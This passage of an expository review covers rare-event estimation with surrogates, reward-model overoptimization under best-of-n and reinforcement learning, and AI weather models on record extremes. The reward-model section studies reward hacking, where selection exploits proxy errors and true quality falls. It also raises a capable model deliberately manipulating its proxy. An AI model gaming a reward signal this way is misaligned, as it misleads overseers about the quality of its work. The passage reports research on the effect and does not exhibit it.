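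After 570 draws, her estimate will be about 2.9 in 10 million, half the true value, with an apparent standard error of 10 per cent. She computes that standard error from the spread of the weighted draws, none of which came from the compression failures, so those failures can't affect it. More draws make the standard error more misleading, because after 57,000 draws it falls to 1 per cent while the estimate is still half the true value.

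Dubourg and colleagues state the formal condition for avoiding this, which is that q must be positive wherever a failure is possible. A normal distribution is positive everywhere, so this proposal meets the condition and the estimate is unbiased in theory. But a draw from it falls below −5 less than once in 10²³ attempts, and when it does, its weight is above 10¹⁶. The missing half of the answer comes entirely from these draws, which in practice will never happen. An engineer can't detect the problem from her estimates, and a proof that the method is unbiased doesn't rule it out.

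A common remedy is to mix some of the original distribution into the proposal. Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, use

q(x) = (1 − η) q̂(x) + η p(x)

where q̂ is a proposal built from a Gaussian process and η is the share of draws that ignore the surrogate. They reduce η slowly enough that draws from p never stop altogether. They prove that, under conditions including a surrogate that becomes accurate as runs accumulate, the proposal converges to the ideal one. Mixing also prevents enormous weights, because no weight can exceed 1/η.

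The proof applies as the number of runs goes to infinity, but the method is meant to work with a few hundred. If η is 0.1, the engineer in the two-sided example should expect to make about 35 million draws before an unguided one lands on a compression failure. In practice, most of the protection has to come from the Gaussian process, which can assign a substantial failure probability to regions where it has no data.

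One of their tests shows this on the Herbie function, a standard test function of two inputs with four separate failure regions. The first five runs missed three of the four regions, but the method had found all of them by the 45th run. Only about one random input in 500 fails in this test, so draws from p are unlikely to have found the missing regions. The surrogate's uncertainty probably led the search to them. The search depends on the Gaussian process being uncertain in the right places. If the true function has a narrow dip between two tested points and the model assumes the function is smooth, the model can be confidently wrong there.

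| Test problem | Inputs | True failure probability | True runs before the estimate was accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbie function, lower threshold | 2 | 2.0 in 1,000 | about 100 |
| Herbie function, higher threshold | 2 | 9.1 in 100,000 | about 200 |
| Four-branch function, higher threshold | 2 | 7.1 in 10,000 | a few hundred |
| Bending of a beam fixed at one end | 4 | 3.5 in 10,000 | about 75 |
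| Shaft under bending and twisting | 5 | 4.7 in a million | fewer than 100 |

These descriptions of the results are Renganathan and Booth's own, and their paper graphs the errors without giving percentages. For the shaft, plain Monte Carlo would need about 21 million runs for a standard error of 10 per cent, far more than their method uses. But all the problems have five inputs or fewer. Renganathan and Booth acknowledge that the method scales poorly to many inputs and that sharp jumps in the true function could slow its convergence.

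It is also unclear how much of this accuracy comes from correction. The final estimate adds a failure probability computed from a very large number of surrogate predictions to a correction based on comparing the surrogate with the true runs. On the Herbie function, a simpler estimate that used only the weighted true runs was consistently too low.

The same runs also train the surrogate. Dubourg and colleagues note that a Gaussian process fitted to noise-free runs reproduces them exactly. The correction term can therefore find errors only in runs that the current surrogate has not yet used. The good results show that the surrogates had become accurate on these problems, but they are weaker evidence that the method would correct an inaccurate one. An independent check requires keeping some true runs out of the training data, as Dubourg and colleagues did with their 250.

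### Upper bounds

An engineer certifying a bridge or a reactor may need an upper bound on the risk more than a best estimate. Bousquet (2024), in *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates*, reviews methods for computing such bounds. He argues that most surrogate methods lack the guarantees that safety-critical uses require, because their proofs assume an unlimited number of runs. A bound of 1 would always be valid but uninformative, so a useful bound should also be within a factor of ten of the true probability.

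Some bounds need no surrogate but assume something about the true system. One method assumes that g differs between any two inputs by at most a known constant L times the distance between them. It divides the input space into cubes and runs the true system at the centre of each. If g at the centre is more than L times half the cube's width, every bracket in that cube is safe. The method splits the undecided cubes and repeats, and the upper bound is the total probability of the cubes not yet proved safe.

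With d inputs and n runs, the gap between the upper and lower bounds shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(d−1)), and no method can do better in general under the same assumptions. Halving the gap takes twice as many runs with two inputs and 512 times as many with ten. The engineer also has to know L, which is hard to establish for a real structure.

Another method assumes that g is monotonic, meaning that each input has a direction in which changing it never makes the bracket stronger. If a bracket breaks under one load, every thinner bracket must also break under a heavier load. Each true run therefore determines the result for a whole block of inputs.

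| Assumption or method | Inputs | True runs | True failure probability | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known limit on how fast g changes | 1 | 32 | 2.1 in 1,000 | 2.5 in 1,000 |
| Monotonic g | 3 | 200 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
| Monotonic g | 5 | 250 | 1 in 10,000 | 6 in 10,000 |
| Monotonic g | 6 | 300 | 1 in 1,000 | 12 in 1,000 |
| Surrogate trained to err on the safe side | 10 | 100 | 5 in 100 | 10 in 100 |

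These typical results from Bousquet's review are valid bounds, and some are close to the true values. But they become looser as the number of inputs grows, and he notes that the probabilities in research papers are still too high to represent severe industrial risks.

A surrogate can also give an upper bound on the failure probability if the engineer makes it pessimistic. She tests it on fresh brackets, finds the largest amount by which it overestimated strength, and subtracts that amount from every later prediction. Bousquet uses an existing theorem to work out how many brackets the engineer must test to be confident that the bound holds. If the true failure probability is 1 in 10, she needs about 512 tests to limit the chance of a false bound to 1 in 10. If it is 1 in 100, she needs about 8,280 to limit that chance to 1 in 100.

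For a probability of 1 in a million, the same formula gives about 200 million tests. Plain Monte Carlo would need only 100 million for a standard error of 10 per cent, so there is no point in using a surrogate with this guarantee for events that rare. As with ordinary testing, random tests seldom include the rare inputs on which the surrogate may be badly wrong.

Bousquet also tried the approach with far fewer runs, using small neural networks trained on 50 examples per input variable. He kept only networks that predicted well by ordinary measures. With two inputs and a true probability of 1 in 10, the average upper bound was 1.1 in 10, and 8 per cent of the bounds were below the true probability. With four inputs and a true probability of 1 in 1,000, the average was 6.2 in 1,000, yet 34 per cent of the bounds were too low. The bounds were looser on average and less reliable in the second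 case, which Bousquet considers unacceptable.

The successful methods in this field need fewer runs because they assume something about how the true system behaves between tested inputs, such as that g is smooth, that it changes no faster than a known rate, or that it is monotonic. Without any such assumption, the only way to rule out a small pocket of failures is to draw enough random inputs that one would probably land in it. Accepting the assumption demands less than trusting the model, because engineers often have good physical reasons for it. Thicker steel, for example, is stronger, other things being equal. But someone who distrusts extreme predictions can reasonably ask what justifies the assumption in the untested region.

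### Querying the truth

The case for correction depends on being able to measure true outcomes at chosen inputs. A laboratory can do this by deliberately making and breaking thin, flawed brackets. An engineer who has only records of past failures can give more weight to the thin brackets in them, but if there are none, she can't learn how thin brackets behave by reweighting the others. Offline searches have the same limit because they allow no new tests.

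The engineer also needs to be able to do hundreds of true runs, and she needs to know p(x), the distribution of real inputs. If thin, flawed brackets are ten times as common as she thinks, and they account for nearly all failures, her estimate will be about ten times too low. More true runs won't reveal this error, because a run only shows whether a given bracket fails, not how common such brackets are.

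In most of this work, the "true system" is a simulation. Dubourg and colleagues describe a surrogate as a model of the model, which approximates the simulation as the simulation approximates the real world. Their correction removes the error that the surrogate adds, but if the simulation leaves out buckling, for example, the corrected estimate will too.

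## What happens to learned reward scores under heavy selection

A reward model scores a language model's answers by how much people would like them. It learns from pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. Developers use its scores to choose among answers or to train the language model further. Reward models provide some of the best-measured evidence on the effects of selection, because researchers can easily generate thousands of answers to one question and track the quality of the selected answers as selection gets stronger.

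### The gold-score experiments

Measuring the harm from selection requires knowing the true quality of each answer, but human ratings are too expensive to collect in the numbers needed. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the gold score, as the truth. In each pair of answers, this gold model labelled the one with the higher gold score as better. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then selected answers by the smaller models' proxy scores and compared the results with the gold score.

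As selection grew stronger, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues set the average gold score of unselected answers to zero and wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence. The formulas that fitted best were

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

where R is the average gold score and α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. A larger α means a faster initial gain, and a larger β means that further selection undoes the gain sooner.

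Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that d, or four times the KL divergence. If the peak were at 3 nats, which corresponds to choosing the answer with the highest learned reward from about 54, then choosing from 440,000 would give an answer no better on average than a random one. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the gold score returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

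The best-of-n formula also correctly predicted new results. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), before they ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach its peak and to decline from it. KL divergence is therefore a poor measure for comparing the strength of selection between methods, though it works well within one method.

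Larger reward models reached higher gold scores and had a smaller β. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change the gold score, while four times as many different comparisons improved it substantially.

Changing the language model that wrote the answers made less difference. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion because its answers were better to begin with. But the two models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gaps between their proxy and gold scores were nearly the same. The experiment showed no sign of the effect Yudkowsky expects, in which a more capable system finds errors that a weaker one would miss. However, it compared only two sizes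 of model, and Gao and colleagues thought neither was capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart. If longer answers are always better in the training comparisons, for example, the reward model learns to score length, and selection then favours answers so long that extra length no longer helps. They favour this explanation partly because independent, normally distributed noise can make the proxy too optimistic but can't make the gold score fall. They acknowledge that other kinds of noise could, so extremal Goodhart is their expectation, which the experiment didn't establish.

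### How much selection the training data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of training data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. They found that the highest achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of training comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence.

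Both parts of the formula reflect how slowly the highest of n normal draws grows, at about √(2 ln n) standard deviations. The KL divergence K of best-of-n is roughly ln n, so the gain can grow only as the square root of K. The amount of data limits the gain in a similar way. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the most anyone can do is choose the best of the answers they have information about. The gain is therefore at most about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations, and less if many of those answers are irrelevant to the question.

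The new formula keeps the square-root rise that Gao and colleagues found, but the useful amount of selection now depends on the amount of data. Developers should let the KL divergence grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. More data therefore brings slow returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40 per cent.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula over that range, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They took the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. When the labels always matched the gold score, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score. When random noise reversed about a third of the labels, it explained 95 to 96 per cent. With the smallest proxy, a line in ln M fitted about as well, so the results are stronger evidence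 for slow growth than for the exact square root. Lines in M or √M fitted much worse in every test.

The theory explains how a shortage of data can stop the gain from growing, but not why the gold score falls. Aouad and colleagues show that a proxy can come close to the limit by using an ideal one, which gives each answer its average true reward given the comparisons. This is the same kind of estimate as Smith and Winkler's shrunken one, so it stays correct on average after selection. With this proxy, selecting harder than the data support would waste effort without making the answers worse. For the gold score to fall, the reward model must also overrate some of the answers that selection finds.

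### Best-of-n on questions with checkable answers

Mathematics and programming problems need no gold model, because a computer can check whether an answer is correct. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) used a public collection with 32 answers to each question, written by four language models. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks covering mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. Of the 65 combinations of task and reward model, they identified four in which best-of-n reduced accuracy, all in programming.

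| Reward model | n with the highest accuracy | Fall from that accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 2 | 5.9 |
| Starling-7B | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 17.1 |
| Nemotron-340B | 1 | 7.6 |

Only Eurus shows the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues described. With the other three reward models, choosing the higher-scored of two programs was already worse than picking one at random, because the models tended to score wrong programs above correct ones. This is a failure of ordinary ranking that occurs without extreme selection. Even a large reward model can fail this way, as Nemotron, one of the three, has 340 billion parameters.

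Gui and colleagues also generated 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems and 1,319 school-level ones, and scored the answers with four reward models. When the reward models received the question and answer in the usual format, accuracy never fell by a statistically significant amount.

Accuracy did fall when one reward model, Tulu-3 8B, scored answers to the competition problems without the questions. It peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at n = 256. The fall nearly disappeared when Gui and colleagues kept the usual chat format and replaced the question with a placeholder, so the missing question can't be the whole explanation. They suggest that the altered format may have contributed. This would fit the extremal account, since the reward model was scoring inputs in an unfamiliar format, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

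These tests stop at n = 32 or n = 256, so they provide little evidence about very strong selection. Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. With Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, average accuracy rose from 33 per cent at n = 32 to 39 per cent at n = 8,192, and it was still rising. Accuracy also rose steadily with two smaller Skywork models and one from the Allen Institute for AI.

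Averages can hide problems on which accuracy falls. When Yano and colleagues looked only at those problems, accuracy peaked at an n of 512 or less and then dropped sharply. With the same Skywork model, it fell from 16 per cent at n = 256 to 5 per cent at n = 8,192. They picked these problems because accuracy fell on them, so the figures show how severe the falls can be but not how common they are.

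### Can tail measurements predict a fall?

Heavy-tailed errors could explain these falls, but the open reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured appeared to be light-tailed, even when they used a search algorithm to look for text with extreme scores. Light-tailed errors can still cause harm if they are larger for bad answers than for good ones.

Yano and colleagues found signs of such uneven errors. They compared the scores of correct and wrong answers for six reward models on three sets of answers. Correct answers had the higher average score in all 18 comparisons, but wrong answers had the higher variance in 16. Across individual problems, both were true in 71 per cent of cases. If the scores were normally distributed, best-of-n accuracy in those cases would approach zero as n grows.

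That 71 per cent is not the share of cases in which accuracy fell, and "eventually" can mean an impossibly large n. With the averages that Yano and colleagues report, the turnover formula gives an n of about 22 for one reward model on school-level mathematics and more than 10³⁰ for another on competition mathematics.

Variance can also be misleading when scores are skewed. In the school-level results, the wrong answers' scores had a longer tail on the low side with all six reward models. Some of their extra variance therefore came from answers with very low scores, which best-of-n almost never selects.

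Gui and colleagues measured the upper tail more directly. They ranked the answers to each question by score and recorded how often the answers at each rank were correct. If Q(u) is the accuracy at rank u, on a scale from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, then

accuracy of best-of-n = ∫ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du

The factor nuⁿ⁻¹ is the density of the highest of n ranks. For n = 64, about half its weight is on the top 1 per cent of answers. As n grows, best-of-n accuracy can fall only if Q decreases with rank somewhere. A flaw limited to the top thousandth of answers has little effect until n approaches 1,000.

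Gui and colleagues summarized each combination by its tail excess, the accuracy among the top eighth of answers minus the average accuracy. It was negative in six of the 65 combinations. All six were in programming, and they included the four in which accuracy fell.

They then tested whether tail excess could predict when a limit on n would help. For each combination, they used half the questions to calculate the tail excess and choose a limit, then tested the limit on the other half. They repeated this with the halves swapped, for 130 tests in total, and the limit clearly helped in nine. Tail excess predicted those nine very well. When one of the nine was compared with one of the other 121 at random, it had the worse tail excess 98.3 per cent of the time.

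On the real reward models, ranking accuracy (the share of pairs in which the correct answer outscores the wrong one) predicted whether selection would do harm almost as well as the measure that concentrates on the tail. It scored 97.2 per cent, and the difference was within the margin of error. The spread of the scores alone, which can be measured without checking any answers, did worse than chance. But in simulations where errors were largest for the worst answers, strong selection did harm in one case even though ranking accuracy was 83 per cent.

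The curve Q can also show where accuracy will fall, but this is closer to measurement than to prediction, because anyone with enough checked answers to estimate Q can directly calculate the accuracy of best-of-n at each n up to the number of answers collected. Gui and colleagues prove that no observed curve can rule out a fall beyond that number.

### Early stopping and ensembles

On the six combinations where the tail excess was negative, the limits on n chosen by Gui and colleagues raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points compared with always taking the best of 32. The average gain over all 65 combinations was 0.85 points. A softer selection rule, which does not always choose the top-scoring answer, gained about as much on the six.

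Choosing these limits requires checked answers, but Yano and colleagues' stopping rule does not need them. The table compares that rule with always taking the best of 8,192 answers.

| Reward model | Accuracy on all problems, without and with stopping | Accuracy on problems where it fell, without and with stopping | Computation saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3% → 37.3% | 3.7% → 7.9% | 28% |
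| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 37.5% → 37.6% | 17.9% → 20.0% | 21% |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 39.5% → 39.4% | 4.9% → 8.6% | 28% |
| Allen Institute Llama-3.1-8B | 34.3% → 35.0% | 5.7% → 11.6% | 32% |

Stopping early saved a fifth to a third of the computation and barely changed overall accuracy. On problems where accuracy fell from its peak, stopping early recovered only about a quarter to a half of the loss. The stopping rule assumes that correct answers score higher on average than incorrect ones. This was false in 11 per cent of cases, but only 1.4 per cent had the combination of means and variances that could make the rule stop when further sampling would have helped.

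Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty in reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping training early. The penalty did not raise the gold score available at a given KL divergence, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

An ensemble combines several reward models, for example by averaging their scores, to improve the score itself. Averaging five models with independent errors of equal size cuts the variance of the error to a fifth. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to three-fifths. An error that all five models share, such as overrating long answers, doesn't shrink at all. Aouad and colleagues cite experiments in which ensembles reduced the harm from strong selection. Eisenstein and colleagues, who ran some of those experiments, conclude in their paper's title that ensembles do not eliminate the harm.

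### What causes the gold score to fall?

In the experiments of Gao and colleagues and of Aouad and colleagues, the gold score itself comes from a learned model.

| n | Subject of the selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold model correctly scored the tornado far below the sponge, the usual answer to the riddle, but it gave its highest score to the pothole.

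Such errors could bias the results in either direction. If the proxy and the gold model overrate the same bad answers, selection will raise both scores and the harm won't appear in the results. If the gold model underrates unusual but good answers, its scores may fall when human ratings would not. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't measure differences between the gold score and what people actually want. The tests with checkable answers largely avoid this problem, but they cover only tasks that a computer can mark.

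Even a real fall in quality doesn't show that the selected answers lie outside the training support. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the labels always agreed with the gold score, so mistaken labels can't explain the fall. But the reward models could still have made larger errors on bad answers than on good ones, even among familiar kinds of answer. Larger reward models trained on the same 90,000 comparisons also had a smaller β, so the amount of data can't be the only factor.

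Thin data are a more plausible cause of the fall when selection is stronger. The training comparisons in that experiment contained about 180,000 answers from the language model. If best-of-n sampled from the same distribution, about 180 of those answers would be in the top 1/1,000 by proxy score, but only about three would be in the top 1/60,000. A fall at n = 60,000 could therefore easily reflect a lack of similar examples, while a fall well before n = 1,000 is harder to explain that way. This is only a rough guide, because answers with similar scores can have very different content. Reinforcement learning can also move outside the range of the training data more easily than best-of-n, because it can make answers common that the original model would almost never have written.

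Researchers could learn more by training several reward models on separate sets of comparisons and scoring the same selected answers with each one. If one model had overrated those answers because of chance features of its training set, the others would usually score them lower. If every model had learned the same mistaken rule, for example that longer answers are always better, all the scores would be too high.

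## How weather models and design models do beyond their training data

The reward-model experiments did not settle whether scarce training data caused the fall in quality. Weather forecasting allows a cleaner test, because researchers can remove one kind of storm from the training data, retrain the model and compare its forecasts with real storms of that kind. Most AI weather models are neural networks that take the current state of the atmosphere and predict its state some hours later. Repeating this step produces a forecast for several days. These models learn mainly from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. Conventional weather models instead solve the physical equations for air flow, heat and moisture.

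### Removing the strongest cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained the AI model FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015. For one version, they removed every sample in which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Because stronger cyclones have lower central pressure, this removed roughly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, along with a quarter of the training data. For a control version, they removed a quarter of the data at random but kept the strong storms. They tested the models on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, which is roughly Category 5 in ERA5 data.

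The control version forecast these storms about as well as a version trained on all the data, although both made them somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong storms did much worse. Its storms strengthened much more slowly once they neared 988 hPa, and their typical pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, nearly all the forecasts from the other two versions reached Category 5. Every forecast from this version stayed above 980 hPa for five days, and nothing in the output would have warned a forecaster that the prediction was unreliable.

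Ordinary tests did not reveal the problem either, because all three versions had similar accuracy on global weather and on Category 1 and 2 storms. Removing the strong storms also hardly affected the predicted tracks. The control rules out the smaller training set as the cause. This is direct evidence that a lack of similar examples can cause large errors on extremes without reducing average accuracy. But the test storms were at least 18 hPa deeper than any tropical storm in the reduced training set, so the experiment shows little about storms just beyond the edge of the data.

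Sun and colleagues also removed strong storms from the training data one ocean at a time. The version trained without strong western Pacific storms still predicted that all 13 test storms there would strengthen, and it did about as well as the full version on 3 of them. The version trained without strong North Atlantic storms also had some success there.

The training data for the version without strong tropical cyclones still included many storms outside the tropics with equally low pressures, but these did not help it forecast strong tropical cyclones. Storms outside the tropics draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from heat released by condensing water, so their winds and pressure develop differently. FourCastNet could generalize from strong tropical cyclones to those in a new ocean, but not from weak tropical cyclones to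 strong ones.

Physical errors in the forecasts do not explain this result. Well above the surface, the winds around a cyclone should roughly balance the pressure forces. Within about 200 km of the centre, neither the full version nor the version trained without strong storms reproduced this balance, yet the full version forecast the storms' strength fairly well. Sun and colleagues conclude that enforcing the balance might not improve forecasts of unseen storms. They expect other AI weather models to have the same difficulty, but they tested only FourCastNet, which is older than most competing models and takes less computation to train.

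### Record heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026; first released as a preprint in 2025) makes a broader comparison. It counts a record whenever a place was hotter, colder or windier than it had been in that calendar month between 1979 and 2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land. These records are not independent, because one heatwave can break records at many neighbouring grid points.

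Three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) were usually more accurate over all weather than HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. For record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, and its advantage was greatest in the first few days. The AI models forecast temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records, and they predicted too few records of every kind. The results for 2018 were similar.

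The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data, but errors can grow this way without a cap. Suppose temperatures are normally distributed and the best possible forecast explains 90 per cent of their variance. When the true temperature is t standard deviations above average, the forecast will be 0.9t above average on average, leaving a mean shortfall of 0.1t. With a hard cap at the old record, the shortfall would grow faster, approaching one degree for every extra degree when the weather broke the record by a wide margin. How steeply the errors grow is therefore better evidence of a cap than their near-proportional growth.

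Testing only on days when a record occurred can also favour a model that predicts extremes too often, because the test leaves out the days with false alarms. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried several other tests. One used only cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record, and HRES still had smaller errors.

### Forecasting the whole distribution

In October 2026, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues argued in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that this comparison was unfair. The AI models had learned to minimise squared error, so each forecast was an average of the possible outcomes and less extreme than many of them, whereas HRES simulates one possible outcome.

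This objection explains why the AI models predicted too few records, but it does not fully explain why HRES had smaller errors when records occurred. Suppose the AI forecast captures the predictable 90 per cent of the variance in temperature, and HRES captures the same 90 per cent but adds an independent simulated fluctuation for the rest. On days when the true temperature is three standard deviations above average, both forecasts will average 2.7 standard deviations above it. The root-mean-square error will be 0.42 standard deviations for the AI forecast and 0.53 for HRES, because the fluctuation only adds noise. HRES's advantage must have another cause, such as better information about extremes, a tendency to forecast them too often, or a failure of the AI models to extrapolate.

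Wessel and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing ensembles, sets of forecasts meant to represent the range of possible outcomes. For heat over land in 2022, they tested two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext2, against the European Centre's physics-based ensemble and a statistically corrected version of it. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome (1 for a record, 0 otherwise).

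| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for records | Records observed for every 100 forecast | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | (baseline) | 148 | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 72 | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | about 95 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext2 | 24% | about 97 | 9–17% |

The first two measures are for forecasts three days ahead, and the last is for forecasts 12 hours to five days ahead. The physics-based ensemble predicted far too few records, so using physical equations did not guarantee reliable probabilities for extremes. Correcting the ensemble greatly reduced the number of records it missed entirely, but made it predict too many records.

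These results depend partly on which data the forecasts are scored against. The table uses the European Centre's operational estimate of the weather at the time each forecast started. That estimate contains 795,818 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. When scored against ERA5, the two AI ensembles had worse Brier scores for records than the physics-based ensemble at 72 hours and better ones at 84 hours.

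Readings from 5,778 weather stations provide a more independent check. WeatherNext2 improved the Brier score for records by 10 per cent at 72 hours and 19 per cent at 84 hours, and WeatherGen improved it by 7 and 16 per cent at the same lead times. But 50 to 52 per cent of the station records were hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for the physics-based ensemble. The evidence covers one year and one variable, and Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that it does not rule out problems with extrapolation.

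Results for tropical cyclones are more mixed. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested AI ensembles on 178 storms. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext2, predicted location better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms from 2025 that had enough usable forecasts. An operational version of GenCast, the model behind WeatherGen, did so for 78 per cent. Both also located the strongest winds more accurately, but they tended to underestimate the strength of those winds, and the physics-based ensemble's estimates of strength were closer to the reference.

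Some of this weakness may come from the training data. ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, and both models trained on it first and then on the European Centre's operational data. Their storms remained about as strong as ERA5's. Training on more ERA5 storms would not correct this error, because those storms are also too weak.

### What the successful forecasts had in common

Most of the successes involved a mechanism the model had seen in training, but in a new place. FourCastNet could forecast some strong Pacific cyclones after training on strong cyclones elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues note that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024 well, possibly because similar storms had occurred in other regions. Many local heat records may be easier to predict for the same reason. A temperature that would break London's July record is unremarkable in southern Spain,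 and the weather patterns that bring hot air north may also resemble earlier ones.

Cyclone tracks were also easy to predict for a reason unrelated to extrapolation. They depend largely on winds across a wide area, which are not rare even when the cyclone is. The training data can therefore support a prediction of where a rare storm will go but not of how strong it will become.

This suggests looking for training examples with the same mechanism, rather than checking only whether a value has occurred before in the same place. An engineer with no broken thin plates from one bridge might still learn how they buckle from thin plates on another bridge. She would learn much less from a thick plate that failed at the same load. The rule does not explain why the AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested did worse than HRES on many local records that probably had precedents elsewhere in the world.

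### Searching for the worst weather

Forecasters start from the best available estimate of today's weather, whether or not it leads to an extreme. But because AI weather models are differentiable, researchers can also calculate how small changes to the starting conditions would affect the forecast, and search for the changes that produce the worst weather.

Whittaker and Di Luca (2026), in *Constructing extreme heatwave storylines with differentiable climate models*, applied this method to the heatwave that struck the Pacific Northwest in 2021. They used NeuralGCM, a hybrid model that solves physical equations for the large-scale flow and uses a neural network for processes too small for its grid. Their search minimised

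β × (reference temperature / average temperature) + Σ λᵢ × (scaled change in variable i)²

The first term falls as the target region gets hotter over a five-day period. The second penalises changes to the starting temperature, pressure, humidity and other variables. Each step runs the model forward for 11 days, calculates the gradient and adjusts the starting conditions.

The simulated peak reached 38.9 °C in a 75-step search, compared with 37.0 °C in a 50-step search. The heatwave was up to 3.7 °C more intense than the most extreme member of a 75-member ensemble from the same model. Whittaker and Di Luca checked whether this result was physically reasonable. The search changed the starting temperature by at most 5.0 °C, which was within the ensemble's range. The heat came with a strengthened zone of high pressure, a known cause of heatwaves, and winds and humidity also stayed within the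 ensemble's range. Repeating the search on a finer grid also produced a heatwave hotter than any ensemble member.

All these checks rely on versions of NeuralGCM, so they could share its errors. The 2025 preprint recommended testing the altered starting conditions in a conventional weather model. *Testing NeuralGCM's capability to simulate future heatwaves* (2024) reports that NeuralGCM can reproduce the 2021 heatwave, which was absent from its training data, but tends to make it too weak. The model also leaves out the way dry soil intensifies heat. Whittaker and Di Luca therefore think their estimate is probably conservative. That may be wrong, because the search can favour starting conditions for which the model's temperatures are too high, even if they are usually too low.

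In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used NeuralGCM to look for a storm like Hurricane Sandy, which struck the eastern United States in 2012. They started with Hurricane Fiona, which travelled north to Canada in 2022, and searched for small changes that would send it west. In the resulting simulation, Fiona turned towards the US coast and its central pressure fell to 919 hPa, compared with 940 hPa for Sandy.

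The severity of the storm depended on how heavily the search penalised changes to the starting conditions.

| Penalty on changes | Lowest pressure two days later |
|---|---|
| None | 896 hPa |
| Standard setting | 919 hPa |
| 5 times the standard setting | 940 hPa |
| 10 times the standard setting | 950 hPa |
| No changes allowed | 976 hPa |

Hakim and Agrawal describe the choice of penalty as arbitrary, so 919 hPa is not an estimate of the worst storm possible. They also had to penalise rapid changes in the first hour of the simulation, because otherwise short-lived noise built up in the starting conditions as the search continued.

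They also ran the altered conditions on a finer version of NeuralGCM, which produced a pressure of 929 hPa, still lower than Sandy's. They then compared the simulation with weather-balloon records. The simulated storm had strengthened by merging with a trough of cold air high in the atmosphere, where the temperature fell to −22 °C. The lowest balloon readings for the same date and time at two sites in Virginia were −21 °C and −20 °C, although one site had recorded −23 °C two days earlier in the year. The trough was therefore near the limit of past observations. This check uses real measurements but covers only one part of the storm.

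Small changes to the starting conditions can produce an unlikely outcome. Hakim and Agrawal ran 1,000 forecasts with random temperature changes of the same average size, and none came close to the simulated storm's position or strength. Their method can suggest a disaster for emergency planners to consider, but it does not estimate the probability of that disaster. The model's grid is too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane. Even with unchanged starting conditions, the model gave Fiona a pressure of 976 hPa, when the real figure was about 930 to 935.

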